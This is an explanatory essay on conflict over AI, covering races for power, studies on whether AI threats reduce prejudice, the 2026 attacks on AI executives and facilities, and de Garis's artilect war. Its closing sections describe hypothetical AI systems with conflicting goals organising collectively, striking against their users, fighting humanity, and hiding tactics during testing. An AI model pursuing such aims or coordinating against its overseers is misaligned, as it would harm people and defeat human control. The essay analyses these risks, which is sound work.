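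Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should win the race partly to prevent a dictatorship from doing so. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. Governments and companies may clash even if nobody plans a coup. The author's reply to readers of *AI and the Probability of Conflict* suggests that if AGI arrives suddenly, the group that develops it will either become the government or lose control of it to the government.

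The logic of preventive war applies here too. If one faction is about to gain permanent control of a country, its opponents have a reason to act first, and promises of fair elections afterwards are unlikely to reassure them. The race could therefore cause a civil war even if it never caused a war between states. Secrecy can make civil war less likely, because people can't resist a takeover they don't know about, but it also makes the takeover easier.

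### If one side won

*AI and the Probability of Conflict* predicts that if one government or group gained overwhelming power, war would probably end, because the winner could persuade or force everyone else to obey. It adds that people with unchecked power have rarely been kind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that such a monopoly could lead to totalitarian rule that lasts indefinitely.

The losers of the race might have no way to revolt. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or occupying powers. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. An important reason was that soldiers and officials were more likely to change sides when the protesters were peaceful. Strikes also helped, because rulers needed people to work. If AI did both the policing and the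 work, neither protests nor strikes would have much effect. People might still hate the winner, so conflict, in the sense used here, would continue after war had ended.

Fighting could also break out among the winners. Rome had no serious rival around the Mediterranean in AD 69, yet four men held the title of emperor that year as Roman armies fought each other over it. Control of a superintelligence would be worth far more than the Roman throne. A ruler who used it to watch every general and minister might prevent such a fight for a long time, but someone would eventually have to succeed him, and that could start a fight unless the AI decided who it would be.

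## Would a threat from AI unite people?

Governments that race to build superintelligence see each other as the danger. If they came to fear the AI itself, they might have a reason to stop fighting each other. Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if aliens threatened it. In *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, Jackson, Gray and Castelo (2020) compare robot workers to the invaders in the film *Independence Day*, who cause the people of Earth to unite.

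An outside threat could reduce hostility by giving rival groups a goal that they can reach only by cooperating, or by leading people to see everyone as members of one larger group.

### Shared goals

The classic study of shared goals took place in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif split 22 boys, all about eleven years old, into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles. After about a week apart, the staff had the groups compete in a week-long tournament. The boys called each other names, had fistfights and destroyed property, according to the science-video publisher JoVE.

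Sherif's team then tried to make peace between the groups. Getting them to talk or spend time together helped much less than giving them problems they had to solve together, according to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*. For example, the boys pooled their money to see a film and worked together to start a truck.

Sherif had tried a common enemy at an earlier camp, in 1949, where boys from both groups formed a softball team to play outsiders. This brought the groups together, but he left it out at Robbers Cave because a common enemy replaces a small conflict with a larger one. The same objection applies to AI, because uniting people in a war against a superintelligence would not make them better off.

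*The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) describes how much the adults did to produce the fighting. They supplied the matches for burning a flag, inflated scores to increase the rivalry, and let the Eagles win because they feared the boys would otherwise go home. A similar camp in 1953 had failed. Staff there pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other, but the boys grew suspicious of the staff, and one of them found a notebook full of observations about them. For Robbers Cave, Sherif's assistant picked athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive.

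The study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary boys turn on each other whenever they compete. The reconciliation is also less impressive than it looks, because the adults had been stirring up trouble and stopped when it began. Nobody at the camp could gain by leaving the truck broken, whereas a country may hope to gain an advantage by building the AI that others fear.

### One larger group

People favour their own group even when membership is arbitrary. In experiments by Henri Tajfel and others, strangers gave more money to people whom a coin toss had put in their own group. According to the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's common ingroup identity model, people who start to see themselves and their rivals as one group will extend this favouritism to those former rivals.

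The largest such group is humanity. Psychologists call the sense of belonging to it common human identity, or panhumanism. College roommates from different ethnic groups were more likely to become friends if they felt this sense of belonging. But a group usually becomes important to its members by contrast with another group, and humanity has never had one to compare itself with, though AI might become one.

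*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) reviews several problems with the model. Majority members may treat their own habits as the standard for the whole group, and minority members may not want to give up an identity they value. A feeling of harmony can also make people less inclined to act against unfair treatment. A dual identity, such as being both American and Latin American, avoids some of these problems.

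Jeboda and colleagues also tested the model, using AI to deliver the message rather than as the threat. They had 658 non-Latino white Americans talk with the chatbot GPT-4o for five rounds. When it stressed a shared American identity, people were about 0.3 standard deviations less inclined to see Latin American immigrants as a separate group than after a chat about technology. They were slightly more willing to take political action for immigrants, but no more willing to give money or goods, and no more likely to sign up for emails from organisations that help immigrants. A chatbot that argued that the groups were incompatible had no measurable effect.

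### When a threat divides people

The sociologist Georg Simmel observed more than a century ago that an outside conflict can either pull a group together or break it apart. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), Lewis Coser argued that it pulls a group together only if the members already think of themselves as a group worth preserving and believe that the threat endangers all of them, not just some. Arthur Stein, reviewing the research in 1976, added that cooperation must offer some hope of dealing with the threat.

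The attacks of 11 September 2001 met these conditions for most Americans. President Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to about 90% within two weeks. But many people united partly by treating some of their neighbours as part of the enemy. The FBI recorded 481 hate crimes against Muslims that year, up from 28 the year before.

Unity can also end when the danger does, or sooner. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war in 1937 to resist Japan. They were fighting each other again by 1941, while Japan still occupied much of the country, and returned to full civil war soon after Japan's defeat.

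If an outsider is strong enough, some people will join it. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Tlaxcalans fought him at first, then allied with him against their old enemies, the Aztecs. They had more reason to fear the Aztecs, whom they knew, than a few hundred Spaniards. An AI outside human control could likewise offer one country help against another.

The COVID-19 pandemic endangered people everywhere, yet it may have strengthened loyalty to nations more than to humanity. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, mention their own unpublished surveys in China. Between January and June 2020, the average score for national identity rose from 37.9 to 41.4, while identification with humanity did not change significantly. The two surveys covered only 137 and 182 people, and other events could have contributed to the rise.

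AI meets Coser's conditions in only one of the four situations, when it is outside human control and threatens everybody. If rival countries each have their own AI, the threat comes from the rival country. If one group controls the strongest AI, everyone else has a common enemy, but the enemy is that group. An AI that governs people well would have supporters as well as opponents. Even if an AI escaped human control, people would have to agree that it had escaped and was dangerous before they united against it. They might not agree, because AI, unlike an alien fleet, makes some people rich and does useful work for many others.

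### Six studies of robots and prejudice

In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested whether thinking about robot workers makes differences between people seem smaller. They report six studies with 3,312 participants, but the samples they describe add up to 3,022.

In the first study, 181 people rated how anxious various groups made them. Those more anxious about robots tended to be less anxious about immigrants and about people of another race, religion or sexual orientation, but the correlation was weak (−0.18) and can't show that one feeling causes the other. In part of the analysis, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from their ratings. This can produce a negative link by itself, because someone who scores above their own average on one item must score below it on others.

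In the second study, an experiment, some participants read an article about robots increasingly taking human jobs, and others read one saying this was largely a myth. Among the 323 people analysed, those who read the first article were anxious about fewer groups of people and named fewer groups they would refuse to live near. Both differences were about 0.22 standard deviations. If prejudice follows a bell curve, the average reader of the first article was less prejudiced than about 59% of those who read the second. With no difference between the groups, that figure would be 50%.

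The p-values were 0.044 and 0.048, so if the articles had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur by chance nearly once in twenty tries. On a third measure, resentment of immigrants, the difference was smaller and its p-value was above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The study also had no neutral article, so the reassuring article may have raised prejudice instead of the worrying one lowering it. The researchers excluded 75 people who failed questions about what they had read. If different kinds of people were excluded from each group, that alone could produce a difference this small.

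Study 3 was larger, with 599 participants, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. People rated how they would feel about an immigrant, or someone of another race, religion or sexual orientation, as their doctor, boss, politician, military commander or child's spouse. Half of them also rated a humanlike robot for the same roles. This half rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Common human identity could explain the difference, but so could contrast, since almost anyone may seem more acceptable in these roles when compared with a robot.

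In Study 4, 729 people played the treasurer of an imaginary future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among its members. An equal split would have given each person $100. When the community contained only humans, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than white workers. When robots also lived there, the gap was $1.29, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap for Asian workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but the change could easily have been due to chance. The money was imaginary, though the game came closer to measuring behaviour than the questionnaires did.

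Jackson and colleagues ran Studies 5 and 6 to find out why robots might have this effect. In Study 5, 583 people wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce, a time when they felt very anxious, or what they had for breakfast. They then sorted themselves and 12 groups, such as Muslims, gay people and right-wing extremists, into two boxes. Those who had written about robots put about one more group in the box with themselves. People who included more groups were also less prejudiced, so the researchers concluded that robots reduce prejudice by strengthening common human identity.

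But writing about robots had no overall effect on any of the three measures of prejudice. The researchers suspect that the sorting task distracted people, or that the result was a fluke. The link between sorting and prejudice doesn't show that writing about robots reduced prejudice, because tolerant people would probably put more groups in their own box whatever they had written about.

Study 6 used a simpler measure, in which people chose how far a circle labelled "You" should overlap with one labelled "Humanity". The 607 participants included many Black and Hispanic Americans. Those who read about robots felt closer to humanity and rated other groups about 5 points higher out of 100. The results were similar for each ethnic group. However, the text asked them to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which hints at the expected answer.

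Across all the studies, the average reduction in prejudice was 0.26 standard deviations. Reminding people of robots probably makes them a little more generous in their answers about other people, at least for a few minutes. Castelo said in Vice's *No, Robots Aren't Going to Save Us From Racism* that robots certainly won't end racism.

### Automation and hostility to immigrants

Outside the laboratory, automation often goes with more hostility. Jackson and colleagues also compared 37 countries and found that open prejudice increased more in those that automated fastest over 42 years. Rising unemployment explained part of the link. The comparison was based on how fast countries automated, not how many robots they had.

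Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 had grown more in US areas where industry had installed more robots. Nicole Wu's *Misattributed Blame?* (2022) found that American workers in jobs at greater risk of automation were more likely to favour limits on immigration and oppose trade agreements. The Association for Psychological Science's *Rage Against the Machines* reports that, in 12 studies by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, people who resisted automation also tended to feel hostile to immigrants.

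Jackson and colleagues suggest that both sets of results could be right because people blame whichever rival they can see. A worker who watches a humanlike robot take over the next workstation may feel that she and her immigrant colleague are in the same position. If a self-checkout machine or software replaces the job instead, she may not see it as a rival, and may blame the immigrants applying for the scarce jobs that remain.

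This idea is plausible and fits Wu's results well, but the six studies didn't test it directly. If the idea is right, most of today's AI should increase hostility between people, because it has no body and often replaces work without anyone noticing. A chatbot with a name and a voice might be easier to see as a rival.

Eight studies from China are harder to reconcile with the first experiments. In *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025) report that people who felt threatened by robots were less inclined to help others. Two of the studies analysed European surveys with more than 26,000 people each. The 2017 survey is weak evidence because its measure of giving is a country average that closely tracks national income.

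Their experiments are more informative. In one, 400 people read articles modelled on those in Jackson's second study and then said how willing they would be to help a particular person. Those who had read that robots were taking jobs were less willing to help someone from a group they felt no connection with. The preprint, *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (2024), reports average scores of 3.76 and 4.26, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Reading about robots taking jobs made no difference to people's willingness to help someone from their own group.

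Nearly identical articles therefore produced effects of similar size in opposite directions. The two teams measured different things, and a person can think well of immigrants in general but still not want to help one. Their participants also lived in different countries. Xu and colleagues suggest that robots strengthen common human identity only when the threat isn't obvious, but Jackson's participants had also read about robots taking jobs.

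Xu and colleagues also explain why robots might divide people where another threat would unite them. People tend to cooperate when they believe there are enough resources to deal with a danger and that everyone is suffering together. But robots seem to make jobs scarcer, and they harm some workers long before others. In the researchers' studies, the threat of robots made people more worried about humanity's future, and those who worried more were less helpful.

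### Getting to know AI

Using AI may have different effects from fearing it. In surveys of more than 2,600 people in China, Wang and Peng subtracted each person's score for identifying with the nation from their score for identifying with humanity. The difference tended to be higher among people who knew more about how to use AI, with a correlation of 0.30 in the first survey. Merely being around AI products didn't have the same association. People who expected AI to replace almost all jobs also tended to score higher, which supports Jackson's side. But nobody assigned people to learn about AI, so those who did may already have had a more international outlook.

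Humanlike AI can also make people treat others worse. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that when a machine seems to have feelings, people see humans and machines as more alike, and so come to see other people as more like machines. In one experiment, participants who had seen robots show emotion, for example by dancing, were more likely to support inhumane working conditions, such as replacing employees' meals with shakes. In another, contact with emotionally intelligent AI made people less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating their staff.

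LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* reports that the effect reversed when the robots had extreme abilities unlike those of people, and participants then saw other people as more human. A superintelligence would have such abilities, so it might also lead people to see each other as more human. But companies have good commercial reasons to make AI warm and chatty, and most users may meet it in that form.

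Encounters with AI don't always change people's attitudes. *Less Rage Against the Machine?* (Akay, Kanero and Bagci, 2026) reports two studies in which people saw examples of AI discriminating, humans discriminating, or neither. What they saw made no difference to how positively they felt about feminists or about collective action for women.

### From attitudes to war

We can't tell from these results whether there will be fewer wars. The experiments measured small changes in people's answers shortly after they had read or written something, and none showed that the changes would last. If they did, even small changes could matter. For example, if half of a country supported a war and support then fell by 0.22 standard deviations for everyone, the share in favour would drop from 50% to about 41%, which might be enough to stop an elected government from going to war. But the robot experiments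 didn't measure support for war, and a tolerant person may still support one against a government that seems dangerous.

Governments can also fight without hatred. In the bargaining model, a war can begin because each side overestimates its chances or because neither can trust the other's promises. The rulers of Britain, Germany and Russia in 1914 were cousins who wrote each other friendly letters, but their countries still went to war. A shared human identity might make foreign promises easier to trust, but it can't stop a government from breaking its promises after gaining an advantage.

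A common danger could still produce peace, even between sides that felt no friendlier toward each other, by making war worse for both. In the earlier example, two equally strong sides each expected 0.4 of the pot from fighting, so they could settle on any split that gave each side between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose a war would also give an uncontrolled AI a 50% chance of taking everything. Each side would then expect only 0.2 from fighting, and both would do better with any split that gave each side between 0.2 and 0.8.

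The danger could even deter the preventive war in that example. The declining side preferred a war worth 4.4 to a peace worth 3.8, but the same 50% risk would cut the value of war to 2.2. But this works only if leaders believe fighting makes the danger worse. If they think their rival will lose control of its AI unless they stop it, fear of AI becomes a reason to attack.

Rivals have cooperated against a common danger before. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a campaign to eradicate smallpox. Both it and the United States supported the campaign, which succeeded, with the last natural case in 1977. But during the same years the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. Rivals also want AI as a weapon, even though it threatens them both, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

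### Governments in 2026

If fear of AI were already uniting governments, we would expect rivals to accept limits that require them to give something up. So far they have mostly made appeals and voluntary promises. On 23 November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The idea has a prominent supporter, but he can't make any government join.

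Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Some competing companies therefore agreed on safety measures, but the two countries whose rivalry matters most did not join them.

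The United States and China are talking, but they are still arguing over who is taking advantage of whom. In their dispute over copying AI models, each treats the other as the problem and AI as worth having. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models on an "industrial scale" by training their own systems on the models' outputs. Chinese officials had defended the technique in July talks as standard practice, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

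A few months of diplomacy is a weak test, because no AI has yet done enough harm to frighten every government at once. A disaster might change their minds quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their leaders and agreed, with Britain, to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but they remained enemies for another quarter of a century. An AI disaster could also make governments more hostile to each other if each blamed the other's system, especially if they couldn't tell whether the AI had acted on its own or on someone's orders.

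## Whom does violence over AI strike now?

Fear of AI has already led a few people to attack others. An AI model is software that can run in many places at once, so an angry person can do little to it directly. The attacks of 2026 instead struck the head of a company, a city councillor and researchers' offices.

### Attacks on two homes

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Nobody was injured. Three days later, federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas, alleging that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). They allege that after the attack he tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters and told people there that he had come to burn it down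 and kill anyone inside. Police reported finding a document on him that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

He faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm. California prosecutors have also charged him with attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She has since said he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). By early July no court had ruled on his guilt. A judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide only whether the evidence was strong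 enough for a trial.

His motive is also in dispute. The U.S. Attorney promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The defence denies that he wanted to harm anyone and told reporters that he had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the danger from AI, according to Newsday. Prosecutors have complained that the defence blacked out most of a doctor's report on him, Courthouse News reported. Police have also looked for a woman who phoned his hotel to request a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), but a phone call is weak evidence of a plot. An attacker can be mentally ill and also have a political motive, so a verdict may not settle how far fear of AI caused the attack.

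Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "no data centers". Gibson had supported a plan to build a data centre, a warehouse of the kind of computers that AI runs on, in a residential part of the city. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) treats the two attacks as the first in which violent online talk about AI turned into violence against people. The note makes the motive in Indianapolis fairly clear, but it doesn't show who fired the shots or whether they objected to AI or only to having the data centre nearby.

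### Broken windows in Montreal

In mid-September, vandals smashed the windows of a Montreal building that belongs to Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and covered its walls with graffiti, including a call to burn data centres. They also damaged the nearby office of an AI company. Police suspect a group of about ten people, according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026). Officers questioned a 25-year-old woman they had found near the scene, then released her without conditions.

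Mila was a strange target for anyone worried about where AI is heading, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI. The vandals may not have known or cared about this, but either way they picked a building that represented AI in general.

### Threats and lawful protest

Threats are much more common than attacks. The Soufan Center, which studies security and extremism, searched social media for hostile posts about AI and found that a small but growing number were violent. Most of these threatened to sabotage data centres, and some of the most menacing concerned local decisions about where to build them. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes officials facing threats and residents being arrested at public meetings.

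Very few people who write such posts go on to attack anyone. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* advises analysts to look for signs that someone may act, such as a specific target and the ability to reach it, and not to treat opposition to AI as a warning sign by itself. This is sensible because millions of people dislike AI and almost none of them are dangerous.

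Most opposition is lawful. By the end of 2025, hundreds of local groups in 42 American states were opposing data centres, according to Data Center Watch, a research firm cited by the Soufan Center. They complain mainly about water, noise and electricity bills, and many of the groups would probably object as strongly to a noisy factory. Residents held Malaysia's first protest at a data centre construction site in February 2026. In the Spanish region of Aragon, opponents have gone to court, and they seem angrier at elected officials than at the American companies that own the buildings.

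A protest can look threatening even when it isn't a threat. In July, activists laid body bags outside OpenAI's headquarters, with a banner naming the children killed in the strike on the Iranian school. According to *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* (Dellinger, 2026), they were protesting against the company's work for the US Department of Defense. An executive who already feared for his life might well have found the sight frightening, but the protesters were accusing the company of involvement in violence, not calling for more.

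Lawful opposition has also done far more than violence to slow AI down. The attacks led to some repairs and presumably a great deal of spending on bodyguards, whereas Wilkins reports that public resistance was putting about $130 billion of American data centre investment at risk by mid-August.

### How many attacks have there been?

The number of attacks depends on what is counted. Two of the attacks above could have killed someone, and including deliberate damage to AI offices brings the total to three. Counting buildings instead of incidents gives five, because the man accused of attacking Altman's home allegedly went on to OpenAI's headquarters and the Montreal vandals hit two offices. Including threats would make the number far larger, but nobody could say exactly how large, because many officials never report them.

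Motives are even harder to classify. In February 2024, a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco set fire to a driverless taxi, and it is unclear whether anyone there was thinking about AI. During Nepal's protests in 2025, demonstrators burned a data centre in Kathmandu and cut off internet access across the country. The Soufan Center (2025) notes that it was not an AI data centre and lists corruption and unemployment among the grievances behind the protests. The Kathmandu fire would therefore belong in a count of attacks on computing facilities but not in a count of attacks motivated by AI.

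Police have arrested scores of Americans in connection with data centre protests and meetings, but the number of arrests is not a count of attacks, because a person can be arrested for refusing to stop speaking. Some news coverage makes the opposite mistake and describes attacks as protest. Wilkins's headline calls the Montreal vandals protesters, a word that also covers the thousands of people who have opposed data centres without breaking anything.

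### The accountability gap

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher whose argument the Soufan Center summarises, thinks an accountability gap partly explains why anger about AI would turn into an attack on a councillor. AI can do people serious harm without any one person having clearly decided to do it.

Suppose a woman loses her disability payments because a computer program wrongly marked her as fit for work. The engineers who wrote the program have never heard of her. The agency that bought it relied on the seller's tests, and the clerk who notifies her can't change the result. Each of them played a small part in harming her and can truthfully say that someone else made the decision.

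She can complain, but a complaint works best when somebody is clearly responsible and can fix the problem. If AI spreads faster than courts and regulators can adapt, many people may end up in her position. Most will give up or join a campaign. A few may look for someone to punish, and they will tend to choose a visible person or building, such as a famous executive, a local politician or a data centre. Veilleux-Lepage expects that as executives hire more guards, attackers will turn to unguarded people, including local officials.

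The argument is plausible, but Veilleux-Lepage presents it as a theory based on historical comparisons and a few early cases, and he doesn't test it on a dataset. He also doesn't claim that grievances are enough to cause violence. That claim would be hard to defend, because most people with grievances never attack anyone.

The shooting in Indianapolis and the firebombing in San Francisco don't fit the theory especially well either, because in both cases the attacker seems to have thought it was clear who was responsible. Opponents of a data centre usually know who is responsible for it, since councillors vote on such projects in public, and Gibson had openly backed the one in Indianapolis. The man accused of attacking Altman's home apparently feared that AI would wipe out humanity, and police found a document blaming particular executives and investors by name. The theory may fit better if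 large numbers of people start losing their jobs or benefits because of AI, but even then they could direct their anger elsewhere, since workers at risk of automation sometimes blame immigrants.

AI isn't the first thing to spread responsibility in this way. In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man who has come to flatten his house with a tractor. The driver says his orders come from the bank, which gets its orders from the East. The farmer asks whom he can shoot, and the driver replies, "Maybe there's nobody to shoot." Large organisations have long made it hard to find the person to blame, and AI could make it harder by removing even the driver.

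### The Luddites and later attackers

People often compare opponents of AI to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. The original Luddites had narrower complaints than the hatred of technology that the word now implies. In Nottinghamshire they mainly attacked the knitting frames of employers who cut wages or produced shoddy stockings, and they sometimes spared other frames in the same workshop. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Unions were illegal and few workers could vote, so breaking an employer's property was one of the few ways to put pressure on him.

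Luddite attacks on machines soon led to people killing each other. In April 1812, the defenders of a mill in Yorkshire fatally wounded two attackers, and later that month Luddites shot and killed William Horsfall, who owned another mill. Parliament had already made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813, the authorities in York hanged 17 men.

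Today's opponents of data centres have specific local demands, as the Luddites did. But they can vote, sue and organise, which the Luddites could not, and nearly all of them do so instead of breaking things. The man accused in San Francisco resembles the Luddites much less, because he was not trying to protect his trade and nobody has shown that he belonged to an organised group of attackers. He had joined a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, but it distanced itself from the attack, as did many other organisations worried about AI.

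A closer comparison for him, if the allegations are true, is Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who sent or planted bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995. He killed a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist, and injured 23 other people. Kaczynski wanted to bring down industrial society, which he couldn't do with bombs, so he chose individuals to represent it, including a computer scientist, a geneticist and the president of an airline. His last victim, the lobbyist Gilbert Murray, died opening a parcel addressed to his predecessor.

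### Why a few attacks cannot establish a trend

Two attacks on people's homes within a week may be the start of a trend, but numbers this small vary a lot by chance. If attacks occurred independently at a constant average rate of three a year, about one year in five would have no more than one attack, and nearly one in five would have at least five. Someone who compared a year with one attack to a later year with five would conclude that violence had risen fivefold, even though the underlying rate had not changed.

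After a famous attack, journalists and police look harder for an AI motive in the next one, so they count cases as AI violence that they would once have treated as ordinary vandalism. The attacker's illness may also have contributed to the attack on Altman's home. Someone in a mental health crisis may fix on whatever frightening subject is in the news, and in 2026 that was often AI.

Surveys of public opinion are also a poor guide to violence over AI. If 100 million Americans disliked AI and five of them attacked someone over it in a year, only one in 20 million would be an attacker. Dislike of AI could double without any more attacks, or stay the same while attacks increased because a few people copied each other. Copying is a worry because the Soufan Center found a limited but noticeable number of online messages supporting the San Francisco attacker.

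The history of other causes is a better starting point for predicting anti-AI violence than extrapolation from two or three cases. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considers the record of anti-AI violence alongside how earlier terrorist causes emerged. One precedent is sabotage by American animal-rights and environmental extremists. The FBI attributed more than 1,200 crimes to them between 1990 and mid-2004, nearly all against property. The sabotage subsided after a series of arrests and never became a war. Anti-AI violence could follow a similar course, although AI affects far more people's lives than logging or animal testing did.

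Job losses are also a reason to expect more violence. In 1830, English farm workers destroyed threshing machines that had taken away much of their winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) found that riots were much more likely in parishes that had adopted the machines. If AI leaves many people without work or other income, unrest on that scale would not be surprising.

How governments and companies respond will also matter. Researchers quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) warn that telling people AI is both disruptive and inevitable can make them desperate. Mauro Lubrano, who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, fears that the authorities are already repeating mistakes they made with other kinds of extremism, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* (2026). Spying on peaceful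 campaigners could persuade some of them that lawful protest is useless.

### A war over whether to build godlike machines

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains in Japan in the 1990s, forecast a much larger conflict. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicts that humanity will split over whether to build "artilects", his name for machines with godlike intelligence. Cosmists see building them as humanity's highest purpose. Terrans want to forbid it because an artilect might exterminate us. A third group, the Cyborgists, hope to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains, which would alarm the Terrans just as much.

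De Garis argues that the Terrans would have to attack while their opponents were still human, because they would have no chance of defeating an artilect once one existed. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. He extrapolates from the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon's time and concludes that a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons would kill billions.

The Terrans' reasoning is that of preventive war, with survival at stake instead of territory. Their beliefs would have to be extreme to justify it. Suppose a war would kill 30% of humanity and have an even chance of stopping the artilect. Someone who cared only about the number of lives lost would have to put the chance of extermination above about 46% to prefer war to doing nothing. Even then, war would have to be better than every other way of stopping the artilect, such as a treaty with inspections.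 War could also backfire, because a government fighting for survival would be tempted to build the most powerful AI it could.

De Garis's death toll is the weakest part of his forecast. His trend rests on a handful of very large wars, and no war since 1945 has come close to continuing it. His division of people into two camps is also too simple. Many people want AI that cures diseases but not AI that could replace us, and people who disagree about this live in the same countries and often work for the same companies. They are more likely to fight it out in elections and courts than with armies, unless one government supports building superintelligence and another supports preventing it.

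The war he forecasts is about machines, but it is entirely among people because it begins before the machines exist. The smaller conflicts of 2026 were also among people, and future conflicts over AI probably would be too, for some time after superintelligence arrived. If rival countries each had their own AI, an attack on one country's data centres would be an attack on that country. The Soufan Center notes that the war with Iran has shown that data centres in the Persian Gulf may become targets. If one group controlled the strongest AI, anyone who tried to destroy that AI would have to fight the group.

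Even an AI that governed people would have human defenders. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users objected, some of whom thought of it as a friend, that the company restored it for paying customers within days. People who depended on an AI for their income and safety would have much stronger reasons to protect it, so anyone who wanted to destroy it would face opposition from their neighbours. Hostility towards AI would stop being a conflict among people only if an AI had its own aims and could fight for them.

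## Would people and AI go to war while their power is roughly equal?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers an AI that has its own aims and can fight for them. People and AI would both lose by fighting, so in the bargaining model they have a reason to settle, just as two countries do. Goldstein argues that the common obstacles to a settlement would be unusually large between people and AI. He calls the chance of war significant but doesn't put a number on it.

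### What Goldstein assumes

Goldstein assumes that AI has goals that conflict with ours, that it reasons strategically, and that it is about as powerful as humanity.

An AI's goals could conflict with people's because developers reward behaviour they like, and the system may learn a different goal that earns the same rewards. Instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources, adds to the problem. Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will do and planning around it. Goldstein cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 did better than people on most tests of working out what someone else believes or wants.

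The assumption that people and AI have roughly equal power matters most, because a much weaker AI would pose little danger and a much stronger one wouldn't need to bargain. An AI with roughly equal power could do great harm with cyberattacks, biological weapons or drones but couldn't count on winning. Goldstein has AGI in mind, but a superintelligence could also be in this position for a while if it controlled few robots and factories and still needed people to run the power stations.

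Fighting a war also takes organisation, and Goldstein describes how separate AI systems might acquire it. They could start by going on strike against the companies that use their labour, then pool money for research that helps them all. Later they might make common decisions by voting online, set up police to protect one another, and tax each other to pay for all this. They wouldn't need a state of their own. Most wars today are civil wars, and AI systems inside a country could fight its government as guerrillas do.

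### Who would win?

Governments judge a rival's strength partly by counting its weapons and partly by looking at past wars, but neither method would help much in a conflict between people and AI. Weapons would be hard to compare, because some, such as nerve agents, kill soldiers but don't affect computers. There has never been a war between people and AI, and no one can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice exam into its chance of winning one. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, with an AI making decisions faster than people could follow and using tactics it had never shown in testing.

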